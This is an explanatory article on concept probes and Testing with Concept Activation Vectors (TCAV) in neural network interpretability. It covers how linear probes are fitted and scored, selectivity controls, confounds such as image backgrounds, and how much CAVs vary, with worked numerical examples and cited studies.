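# Do Concept Probes Reveal What a Model Represents, and Do They Help People Understand It?

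## What is a concept probe, and what is it supposed to show?

A concept probe is a small statistical model that uses the numbers inside a neural network to predict some property of the input that a person can name. Researchers fit probes to chess programs, image classifiers, language models and systems that grade eye disease from photographs. If a probe can predict from a chess network's internal numbers alone whether a queen can be captured, those numbers carry information about the queen. Researchers have long disputed how much more than that a successful probe shows.

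A neural network is a calculation arranged in steps called layers. The input, such as a chess position, a photograph or a sentence, is first converted into a list of numbers. Each layer takes the list from the layer before, multiplies and adds its entries using a set of weights, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes on a new list. The final layer produces the answer. The numbers that an internal layer computes for a given input are called its activations. Researchers treat them as a vector, because a list of numbers also marks a point in space. For example, AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained to play chess only through games against itself, produces 16,384 activations at each of its 20 main layers for every position.

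The weights start out random. During training, a computer adjusts them a little at a time so that the network's answers on a large set of examples come closer to the desired ones. Nobody assigns a meaning to any activation, so an engineer who inspects the trained network finds thousands of unlabeled numbers.

Probing for a concept requires a precise definition of it. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) defines a concept as a function that takes the network's input and returns a number. Its simplest example is the bishop pair, where the function returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts have whole-number values, such as the difference in pawns, or continuous values, such as a score for how freely the pieces can move. Because the function depends only on the board, anyone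 can compute it for any position, whether or not the network contains anything that corresponds to the concept.

### Fitting and testing a linear probe

The standard probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results, and adds a constant:

score = w·z + b

Here z is the vector of activations, w the probe's weights and b the constant. For a continuous concept, the score is the estimate. For a yes-or-no concept, the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the score s into a value between 0 and 1 that serves as a probability. If the score is positive, the probability is above one half and the probe predicts that the concept is present.

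Suppose a layer has only two activations, and a probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −1. An input with activations (2, 1) scores 2×2 − 1×1 − 1 = +2. The sigmoid turns this into about 0.88, so the probe predicts "present". An input with activations (0, 1) scores 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, which becomes about 0.12, so the probe predicts "absent". The points that score zero form a straight line, and w points at right angles to it, toward the side where the concept becomes more probable. With thousands of activations, the line becomes a flat surface in many dimensions, and w is still at right angles to it. The direction of w is called the concept activation vector, or CAV.

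A researcher runs inputs with known concept values through the network, records the activations, and has a computer find the w and b that make the probe's errors small. The network's own weights stay fixed. For continuous concepts, McGrath and colleagues fitted probes on 100,000 positions and measured their accuracy on 30,000 others.

The second set, the held-out test data, is essential because a probe with thousands of weights and few examples can fit almost anything. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted probes for 148 kinds of object to ResNet50, an image classifier, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without for each probe. Every probe sorted its own 100 pictures perfectly. On new pictures, the average accuracy was 81 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Only the accuracy on new pictures is evidence about the network, so a concept counts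 as decodable only if a probe can predict it on inputs not used to fit the probe.

### Where the method came from

Probing developed in research on language. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language system. A year later, Shi, Padhi and Knight tested how much syntax a translation network had learned without having any built in. Other groups soon ran similar tests on vectors for whole sentences. These researchers were concerned that nobody knew what the vectors captured, and a probe could show this in more detail than a score on a downstream task. Some early papers also drew broad conclusions from high accuracy, at times including claims about how the model performed its task.

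The word "probe" comes from work on images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without disturbing it. They fitted one probe to the raw pixels and one to each of 16 successive blocks of ResNet-50 to predict the category of the object in the picture. The error rate fell at almost every block, from 99 percent at the pixels to 31 percent at the last block.

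Those probes predicted the network's own answer categories. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, extended the method to any concept that a user could illustrate. To define "striped", an analyst gathers photographs of striped things and some random photographs, then fits a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. For some concepts, 30 pictures from an image search were enough. Kim and colleagues called the resulting direction a "concept activation vector" and used it to score how a small step along it would change the network's prediction. Chess suited the approach unusually well because programmers had already coded hundreds of human chess concepts into conventional engines.

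### Why a probe measures ease of reading

A layer computes its activations from the input and from nothing else. It follows that the activations cannot contain more information about a concept than the input does. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality. Write C for the concept, X for the input, Z for the activations, and I for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Then

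I(C; Z) ≤ I(C; X)

Processing an input can lose information about it but cannot add any. The board position already determines whether a player has the bishop pair, so no layer of AlphaZero can contain more information about this than the board does.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that this argument leads to a problem for probing. If different sentences always give different activations, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its activations. Neither computing the activations nor recovering the sentence can add information, so both must contain exactly the same amount of information about any grammatical property. We then know, before fitting a probe, that the network contains as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

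In 2020 the premise was a plausible assumption about one language model, BERT. There is now a proof for the decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current language models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, showed that under standard training two different prompts produce different final states with probability one. They found no exception in billions of comparisons across six models, and they wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from a layer's activations. Their theorem also covers networks with random weights, before any training. Information content in this sense therefore cannot distinguish a language model that has learned grammar from one that has learned nothing. (The theorem does not extend to every network. A layer of an image classifier or of AlphaZero may well lose information for good.)

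Layers do differ in how hard the information is to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to a hex dump of the same image, which shows the file's bytes as rows of characters. The dump contains no less information, but a person who met the lion on the savannah could read only the photograph in time to react.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the intuition exact. They fix a family V of predictors that a reader may use, for example all linear ones, and define the usable information in Z about C as

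I_V(Z → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | Z)

The first term is the lowest average prediction loss that any member of the family can reach without access to Z, and the second is the lowest it can reach with access. If the family includes every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. If the family is limited, computation can create usable information. For example, a reader with unlimited computing power can learn as much from an encrypted message as from its plain text, but other readers need the message decrypted. For linear predictors of a continuous quantity, under a standard assumption about the errors, the definition reduces to a multiple of R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains. McGrath and colleagues report R² for their continuous chess concepts. The accuracy of a linear probe therefore measures how much a linear predictor could extract from a layer.

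A probe's score means little without a baseline, and the natural one is the score of the same probe fitted to the raw input. Piece counts are easy to read off the board, so a high score for them deeper in the network doesn't show that the network computed anything. Untrained networks are another useful baseline. Alain and Bengio found that passing handwritten digits through the layers of a small network with random weights cut a probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent.

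What a probing result shows also depends on the choice of probe. Pimentel and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to estimate mutual information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. Others worry that a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of reading out what the network represents. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who gave words random labels so that a probe could succeed only by memorizing them. Non-linear probes were much better at this than linear ones, relative to their accuracy on the real task. Simple probes therefore seem better for studying what is easy to read from the network. The experiments of Pimentel and colleagues also support this view. In six of eleven languages, their estimate of how much BERT's activations reveal about parts of speech was lower than their estimate for a fixed vector per word, which is impossible for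 true mutual information. The estimate fell short because it is difficult to learn to read BERT's activations from a finite sample, and the paper ends by recommending that the field study how easily information can be extracted.

A failed linear probe does not prove that a concept is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc were only 62 to 75 percent accurate. When researchers redefined the concept as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 percent. Other concepts cannot be captured by a single direction, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

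### Four claims that a probe may support

Researchers have used successful probes to argue for four different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe can predict the concept from activations on new inputs | Held-out accuracy, with a baseline |
| Aligned | The probe measures the named concept and not something that merely occurs with it | Inputs on which the two come apart |
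| Used | The model's output depends on the concept | Deliberate changes to activations or concept values |
| Useful | Knowing the concept helps a person | Experiments with people |

Suppose a probe predicts the bishop pair with 90 percent accuracy on new positions. The concept is decodable, but the probe may not be aligned with its name. Players trade pieces as a game goes on, so positions with both bishops tend to come early, when the board is crowded. A probe that measured only crowding could therefore score well without detecting bishops at all. Crowding would be a confound, a property that tends to occur with the concept and so can be used to predict it.

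Confounds can make an image probe fairly accurate even when it hasn't learned its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted a probe for "horse", collected horse-free pictures that it wrongly marked as horses, and fitted a second probe with those pictures as its positive examples. They repeated this for all 148 objects. The second probes had no examples of their concepts to learn from, yet they averaged 74 percent accuracy, against 81 percent for the ordinary probes. Each probe had only about 100 training pictures, far fewer than the chess probes had, so the size of the effect may be different for chess probes, but their accuracy alone still doesn't show that they have learned the intended concept.

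Suppose the bishop probe passes this test too, and tracks the bishops on crowded and empty boards alike. The pair might still have no effect on the moves the network chooses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) created a comparable situation in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense with roughly 80 percent accuracy, about as well as from networks trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. The experiment shows that the task did not require tense, but only an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations, could show whether tense affected the answers.

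Suppose an intervention confirms that AlphaZero's evaluation depends on the bishop pair. A chess player may gain nothing from hearing this, because the player can already see both bishops and wanted to know why they matter in this position. Only a study with people can test whether the information is useful. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tests models that predict named concepts first and compute an answer from them. The study randomly assigns participants to work with no support, with the model's answer only, with the answer and its concepts, or with concepts that they can also edit. The answer-only group is needed to separate the benefit of seeing the concepts from the benefit of seeing the answer. The study also includes items that the model gets wrong, since people may accept its wrong answers.

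A later claim can be true even if an earlier one is false. A model can use a concept that no linear probe can decode, if the network stores it along a curve. A doctor who learns that a retinal photograph shows microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, may reach a better diagnosis even if the network that graded the photograph did not use them.

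## How does a probe become an explanation of a prediction?

A network can carry information about stripes even if stripes don't affect which pictures it labels "zebra". To explain a prediction with a probe, a researcher has to connect the probe's direction to the network's answer. The best-known method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues published together with the concept activation vector. TCAV measures how often moving the network's internal activations slightly toward a concept would raise the score of a given class.

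### From a direction to a score

To test whether stripes matter to a model's prediction of "zebra", an analyst picks one layer and fits a CAV for "striped" in that layer, using striped and random pictures. The analyst then scales the CAV to length one to get a vector v.

Everything the network computes after the chosen layer amounts to a function h, which takes the activations z and returns a score for "zebra". For one zebra picture, the derivative of this score along the CAV is

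S(z) = lim (ε→0) [h(z + εv) − h(z)] / ε = ∇h(z) · v

The symbol ∇h(z) stands for the gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for each activation, how fast the zebra score rises as that activation increases. Multiplying the gradient by the CAV entry by entry and adding up the products gives S. If S is positive, a very small step toward "striped" would raise the zebra score for this picture. The TCAV score is the share of the class for which this holds:

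TCAV score = (class examples with S > 0) / (all class examples)

Suppose the layer has two activations, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), and the class has five pictures.

| Gradient | Calculation | Derivative S | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6×1 + 0.8×0 | 0.6 | Yes |
| (−1, 1) | 0.6×(−1) + 0.8×1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| (0, −1) | 0.6×0 + 0.8×(−1) | −0.8 | No |
| (2, −1) | 0.6×2 + 0.8×(−1) | 0.4 | Yes |
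| (−1, 0) | 0.6×(−1) + 0.8×0 | −0.6 | No |

Three of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/5, or 0.6. A score near 1 means a step toward the concept almost always raises the class score, while a score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, and on a network that grades eye disease. Many results were expected, such as the relevance of red to fire engines, stripes to zebras and Siberian huskies to dogsleds. Others suggested bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither classifier had gender among its labels. Related concepts tend to have overlapping directions, so for many of these comparisons the researchers replaced the random pictures with pictures of rival concepts, such as dots and meshes when they tested stripes.

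### Testing the score against chance

A classifier will find some boundary between almost any two small sets of pictures, so even a "concept" made of random pictures gets a CAV and a TCAV score. The class score is usually a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. When it is, its gradient with respect to those activations is the same for every picture, so even a meaningless CAV gets a TCAV score of either 0 or 1 at that layer.

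Kim and colleagues therefore fit the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value they expect if the concept is unrelated to the class. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter when an analyst tests several hypotheses. Another version compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs fitted with random pictures in place of the concept pictures. In GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras at one layer, but Kim and colleagues discarded the result because it failed the significance test.

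A concept that passes is unlikely to have got its score by chance from one batch of random pictures. But the concept pictures stay the same from run to run, so any flaw in them affects every run. If most of the striped objects are also red, the CAV may partly represent redness, and its score can still be significant. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) showed that a CAV can also depend on position, for example by representing stripes only on the left of the picture. It also found that CAVs for the same concept at different layers do not have equivalent effects on the output, and it recommends testing several layers before drawing conclusions about a model.

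A statistically significant score also doesn't show that a concept is important. If scores vary by about 0.1 between runs, 500 runs are enough to distinguish an average of 0.52 from 0.5, even though a concept that scores 0.52 has hardly any consistent effect.

### What the count leaves out

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each derivative. In the example above, a step toward stripes would raise the class score for most of the pictures, but the five derivatives average −0.04. Kim and colleagues noted that one could use a measure that accounts for the size of the derivatives, and *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) does so by reporting their average. However, a few pictures with very large derivatives can dominate the average.

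A derivative also describes only the effect of a tiny step. Suppose the zebra score stays flat until the activations have moved some distance along the CAV, and then rises. The derivative at the starting point is zero, so the picture counts as one where stripes did not help, even though a larger change would have raised the score.

### An experiment with a known answer

Usually nobody knows which concepts a network relies on, so there is nothing to check a TCAV score against. Kim and colleagues built a test case where they could find out, using pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each one. They trained four networks on versions of this dataset that differed in how often a random word replaced the correct caption. A network could learn to recognize the object, read the caption, or do both. To see which each network had done, they tested it on pictures without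 captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it did not need the caption.

The researchers fitted one CAV to each class's images and another to its captions, with the rest of the picture scrambled. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption, and the TCAV score for the object was high. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions did better without them and had higher TCAV scores for the object. This is the paper's best evidence that TCAV scores track what a network uses. It is also an easy case, because the object and the caption are separate parts of the picture and the researchers could produce examples of each without the other.

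Kim and colleagues used the same networks to test whether people could tell from saliency maps which concept mattered more to a network. A saliency map, the usual explanation for an image classifier at the time, marks the pixels that most affect the class score for one picture. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them two kinds of saliency map. Each person completed six tasks about a single network. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their maps, rated how important the object and the caption were to the network, and stated how confident they were. Participants correctly identified the more important concept only 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

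In the experiment, people could not learn from these saliency maps what the networks relied on. The researchers' own calculations show that TCAV scores matched what the networks relied on. But none of the participants saw a TCAV score, so the study did not test whether the scores would have helped them understand the networks better.

### Graded concepts, curved boundaries and noise

Later researchers changed the method where its assumptions fail. Many concepts come in degrees, for example the size of a cell nucleus, and sorting them into "present" and "absent" throws information away. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, fit a linear regression that predicts the measured value from the activations. The regression's weights give the direction in which the value increases fastest, and the derivative along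 it works as before. They also replace the count with a score called Br:

Br = R² × (mean of S / standard deviation of S)

The factor R² gives a low score to any concept that the layer barely encodes. The ratio is large if the derivatives are similar from picture to picture. For the five zebras, the mean is −0.04 and the standard deviation about 0.56, which puts Br close to zero, while the TCAV score of 0.6 suggests a mild positive influence. In a network that detects breast tumors, the regression for one measure of cell nucleus shape was so unstable that the resulting direction was probably random. The measure still passed the TCAV significance test, but its Br score was almost zero. However, Br does not measure the size of an effect. If every derivative were ten times larger, the mean and the standard deviation would both grow tenfold and Br would stay the same.

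A CAV also requires a flat boundary between the pictures with the concept and those without it. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives an example where no such boundary exists. The activations for tigers, lions, zebras and cows lie at the four corners of a square, with the two striped animals at opposite corners. A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead use a classifier that labels a new point by its closeness to known examples, so the boundary can curve and a concept can occupy several separate regions.

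A curved boundary has no single direction along which to take a derivative, so "Concept Activation Regions" replaces the TCAV score with the TCAR score, the share of a class's examples whose activations fall inside the concept's region. The paper compares both scores with the share of each class that shows the concept according to human labels. For handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and bird photographs, the correlations were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 for TCAR, and 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV.

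The comparison favors TCAR by design, because a TCAR score estimates how often the concept occurs in the class. A TCAV score estimates how much the concept influences the prediction, and a concept can be common in a class without influencing the prediction. TCAR shows more reliably that a concept is decodable, but unlike TCAV, it doesn't measure whether the class score depends on that concept.

Even when a concept lies along a straight line, the weights of a good classifier may point in a different direction. Suppose one activation contains the concept plus some noise, and a second contains only that noise. The best classifier subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights point along (1, −1). But adding the concept to a picture changes only the first activation, so the concept's true direction is (1, 0). If the prediction's gradient for a picture is (1,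 2), the derivative is positive along the true direction (1×1 + 2×0 = 1) but negative along the classifier's weights (1×1 − 2×1 = −1). Using the weights would therefore give the wrong sign for the concept's effect on that prediction.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, avoid this with a pattern-based CAV. For a yes-or-no concept, it is the average activation of the pictures with the concept minus the average of those without it. Noise unrelated to the concept averages out. They tested it on images in which they could add or remove a concept and measure how the activations changed. In the image classifier VGG16, pattern-based CAVs came closer to the true direction than ordinary classifiers did at every layer they examined, although the ordinary classifiers were better at telling which pictures contained the concept. The most accurate probe therefore does not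 necessarily give the best direction for explaining a prediction.

They also generated pictures of artificial birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, with all other parts random. A network can classify these birds only by the defining part, so that part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. With pattern-based CAVs, the scores were as far from 0.5 as possible for VGG16 and two other networks. With CAVs from ordinary classifiers, the scores were closer to 0.5 in two of the three networks. But a property that regularly accompanies the concept also differs between the two averages, so averaging doesn't remove it from the CAV.

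### How much depends on the random pictures?

Two analysts who test the same concept in the same network may get different results because they drew different random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a TCAV score can be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the variance of a CAV is inversely proportional to the number of random examples. They found the same pattern in experiments with images, tables, text, and models that combine images with text.

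In most settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant even as the CAV became more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this largely to pictures whose derivative is close to zero, because a tiny change in the CAV can flip such a picture from "positive" to "not positive". If the true derivative is exactly zero, the picture's label remains a matter of chance however many random examples the analyst collects. They therefore recommend dividing the random examples into many modest sets, computing a TCAV score with each, and averaging the results.

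Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) dispute this advice in *α-TCAV*. Smaller sets produce noisier CAVs, which pull the average score toward 0.5. For example, a picture's true derivative might lie two standard errors above zero when the analyst uses all the examples for one CAV. With normally distributed errors, the picture then counts as positive in 98 percent of draws. Splitting the examples into four sets doubles the standard error, and the picture counts as positive in only 84 percent of draws for each set. The average score is steadier, but it understates the evidence for an effect.

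Their alternative uses all the examples for one CAV and gives each picture a graded vote:

vote = Φ(S/τ)

Here τ is the standard deviation of S from sampling the CAV's examples, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A derivative near zero gives a vote of about one half. Under the assumptions behind this formula, the vote equals the probability that the true derivative is positive. If τ were 0.4 for each of the five zebras, their votes would be 0.93, 0.69, 0.02, 0.84 and 0.07. Their average is 0.51, so the apparent lean toward stripes almost disappears.

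Schnoor and colleagues compared the methods on photographs of birds, with between 40 and 400 examples per CAV. A softer version of the graded vote, tuned to have the same average as the split method, varied least. The methods ranked the concepts in nearly the same order, so an analyst who only wants to know which of several clearly different concepts matters most can probably use any of the methods. The choice matters for weak concepts, where a yes-or-no count on a single CAV is least reliable.

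Researchers must still choose which pictures should serve as the comparison, however many they sample. In the same experiment, Schnoor and colleagues computed a direction for each bird feature in two ways. One compared all birds with the feature to all birds without it, and the other compared birds only within their own species. The share of positive derivatives could differ considerably between the two, because some features are much more common in certain species and the direction computed from all birds partly reflected species.

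Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show why larger samples do not stop a CAV from depending on which population its pictures come from. The expected pattern-based CAV is the average activation for the concept minus the average for the comparison pictures. Collecting more pictures reduces the random scatter around this difference, but drawing them from another population changes the difference itself. As a worst case, they manipulated a CAV directly in a network's activation space and shifted the derivatives for three image classes toward signs, positive or negative, that they had chosen in advance.

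## Does an accurate probe measure the concept it is named after?

A probe is named after the labels used to fit it. A probe fitted to the labels "horse" and "no horse" is called a horse probe, whatever it relies on in the activations. It may have learned the task by itself from its training examples, or it may rely on a confound such as grass.

### Did the probe do the work itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe can learn without help from the network. They studied ELMo, an early language network that gives each word a vector reflecting its sentence, and fitted probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For comparison they used random labels, in what they call a control task. Every distinct word keeps one random tag in all sentences, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appears,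 and a probe has to recognize which word a vector stands for. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the difference between the two results:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
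| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scores 97.3 percent on the real tags, a tenth of a point more than the linear probe, but it can also memorize nearly all the random tags. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo represents. It also often tagged singular names that end in "s", such as the middle word of "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural names, which the linear probe rarely did. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe produced the plural-name tag itself by combining separate signals for "name" and "plural".

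Another comparison, with an untrained network, tests whether training made a concept easier to read, but similar probe accuracies can hide a real change in what the activations make available. Hewitt and Liang fitted the linear probe to a version of ELMo whose context layers had random weights. It predicted the real tags with 96.3 percent accuracy, against 96.6 percent for the second layer of the trained network. But the random tags were much harder to recover from the trained layer (65 percent, against 76 percent for the untrained network). Word identities were less accessible in the trained layer, so the probe must have drawn on something else to predict the real tags equally well.

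Selectivity also has a weakness. It assumes that success on random tags must come from the probe alone, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. The paper tested a probe that queries the language model through a prompt. This probe scored 74 percent on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests had ranked it as the most selective. Hewitt and Liang's own results support the objection, since the same kind of linear probe did ten points better on random tags when it read the untrained layer. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative, which counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that is complicated or needs many examples requires more bits, and researchers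 don't have to tune its size first.

A probe can be highly selective without detecting the concept it is named after. A horse probe that detected only grass would be highly selective, because grass helps to predict the horse labels but not random ones. Random labels expose memorization, but they can't distinguish the concept from a confound, because they are unrelated to both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the usual interpretation of high selectivity, that the probe succeeds because the activations encode the target property, but the test can't show that much.

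A control for a confound has to keep the confound and remove everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies such a control to probes that read internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning. The probes predict whether copying a state into another run will produce the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state comes. One control shuffles the success labels among states from the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. The paper scores its probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. Position can't account for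 that margin, though a confound that nobody thought of still could.

### Probes that learn the background

In photographs, the obvious confound is the scenery. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found it in an experiment with false-positive probes, whose only "positive" examples were pictures that an ordinary probe had wrongly accepted. These probes were almost as accurate as the ordinary ones and pointed in much the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). By comparison, the CAVs for sink and toilet, two objects that are often in the same room, had a similarity of only 0.44. Images generated to match the ordinary CAV for cars contained vegetation and stretches of road, which became much fainter when the researchers subtracted the component that this CAV shared with the false-positive CAV.

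However, part of the resemblance comes from the choice of pictures. The false positives were selected for having activations far along the ordinary probe's direction, so a new probe fitted to them would recover some of that direction even if the direction represented the concept well. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from confounds.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three direct measures of concept alignment. Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after they replace the background of each test picture with a random picture that doesn't contain the concept, so that the background is no longer informative. The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence for the concept that comes from inside the object's outline. Augmentation robustness measures how little a probe's output changes, relative to the total change in activations,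 when they flip the picture, remove its color, add noise or swap the background.

They used these measures to compare several probe designs. ResNet50's activations at the chosen layer form a grid of positions, with the same set of features at each. An ordinary probe gives every feature a separate weight at every position, while a pooled probe gives each feature one weight for the whole picture. A segmentation probe learns from human-drawn outlines to mark where the object is. A mixed probe averages the directions of the classifier and the segmentation probe.

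| Probe | Accuracy (%) | Hard accuracy (%) | Evidence inside the object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 82.9 | 55.1 | 16.1 |
| Pattern-based CAV | 80.4 | 53.5 | 14.3 |
| Segmentation | 63.3 | 59.0 | 23.1 |
| Mixed | 83.1 | 57.1 | 19.3 |
| Ordinary classifier, pooled | 84.8 | 57.1 | 18.6 |
| Pattern-based CAV, pooled | 82.3 | 53.9 | 15.5 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8 | 60.7 | 22.5 |
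| Mixed, pooled | 84.8 | 58.6 | 20.5 |

When the background is replaced, the ordinary classifier does barely better than chance. Some of this drop may come from ResNet50, which never trained on objects pasted into unrelated scenes. But the segmentation probes lose much less accuracy on the same pictures, so the background must explain a good deal of the drop. Pooling also helps. Without it, probes for "building" often relied on one upper corner of the picture, perhaps because the sky tends to be there.

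Pattern-based CAVs came closest to the true direction when Pahde and colleagues tested them on controlled images, but they do worst here because averaging keeps whatever regularly accompanies the concept. If 99 of 100 horse pictures contain grass, the one exception hardly changes the average. Accordingly, more training pictures improved the classifiers and the segmentation probes but not the pattern-based CAVs. Averaging can help when the pictures are varied enough to show the concept without the things that usually accompany it, but with ordinary photographs it does little to keep those things out of the CAV.

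The augmentation scores are less informative because every design scored above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1, and a randomly chosen direction would too. Random directions in a space of this size are nearly at right angles to any given change. Segmentation probes also did best on this measure, but they need outlines, tend to favor textures such as shiny metal, and suit only concepts that occupy a definite place in the picture.

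### One name, several directions

Confounds can also come from the network's own training data. Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a set of artificial pictures of colored and textured shapes, to control which properties occur together. They trained one network on pictures in which all combinations were equally common and another on pictures in which only triangles could be red. Both had to recognize striped triangles. In the first network, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers, but in the second, "red" did too.

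The second network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle, so it is unlikely to have relied on red. The CAV for "red" overlapped with the one for "triangle", which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. When red and triangles occurred only together, the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept. The CAV for "red" also tended to point away from those for "blue" and "green", so it partly represents the absence of other colors.

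Accurate CAVs from different layers can lead to opposite conclusions. In Elements, probes for shapes were over 93 percent accurate at every layer. Yet for the class of solid red squares, the TCAV score for "cross" suggested a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. Nicolson and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect CAVs from different layers to differ. They treat two CAVs as equivalent if adding one at an early layer and running the network forward always gives the same result as adding the other at the later layer. They proved that, if the computation between the layers is smooth, equivalence requires it to be linear apart from a part that repeats exactly along the early CAV, which is improbable in a real network. Strong disagreement was still uncommon in a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, where at least a quarter of the layers contradicted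 the rest for only 14 percent of the concept and class pairs tested.

Consistent scores across layers do not prove that a CAV is good, as Nicolson and colleagues showed with skin cancer. They trained a network to recognize melanoma and fitted CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. The CAVs' accuracy was only 50 to 65 percent with random pictures as negative examples, and 60 to 75 percent with pictures of lesions that lacked the feature. The TCAV scores looked convincing because they were consistent across layers and irregular features counted toward cancer, as a doctor would expect. But with the second set of negatives, CAVs with opposite meanings were often the most similar to each other. This was probably because "regular" and "irregular" shared the same negative pictures, so both CAVs largely separated lesions with any such structure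 from lesions without it. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores.

They recommend checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities, and mapping the size of a CAV's weights across the picture. In the melanoma network, such a map showed that the CAV for dark borders depended mainly on the top edge. Flipping the training pictures at random made the probe more accurate, but the map stayed lopsided.

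The source of the pictures also matters. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier using two collections of labeled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. For each of 32 concepts found in both collections, they fitted one CAV on ADE20k and another on Pascal. The probes ranked pictures well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal, but the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. They also approximated the classifier's predictions with a weighted sum of the concepts that people had marked in each picture. The leading concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when they used ADE20k, but plaything and road when they used Pascal.

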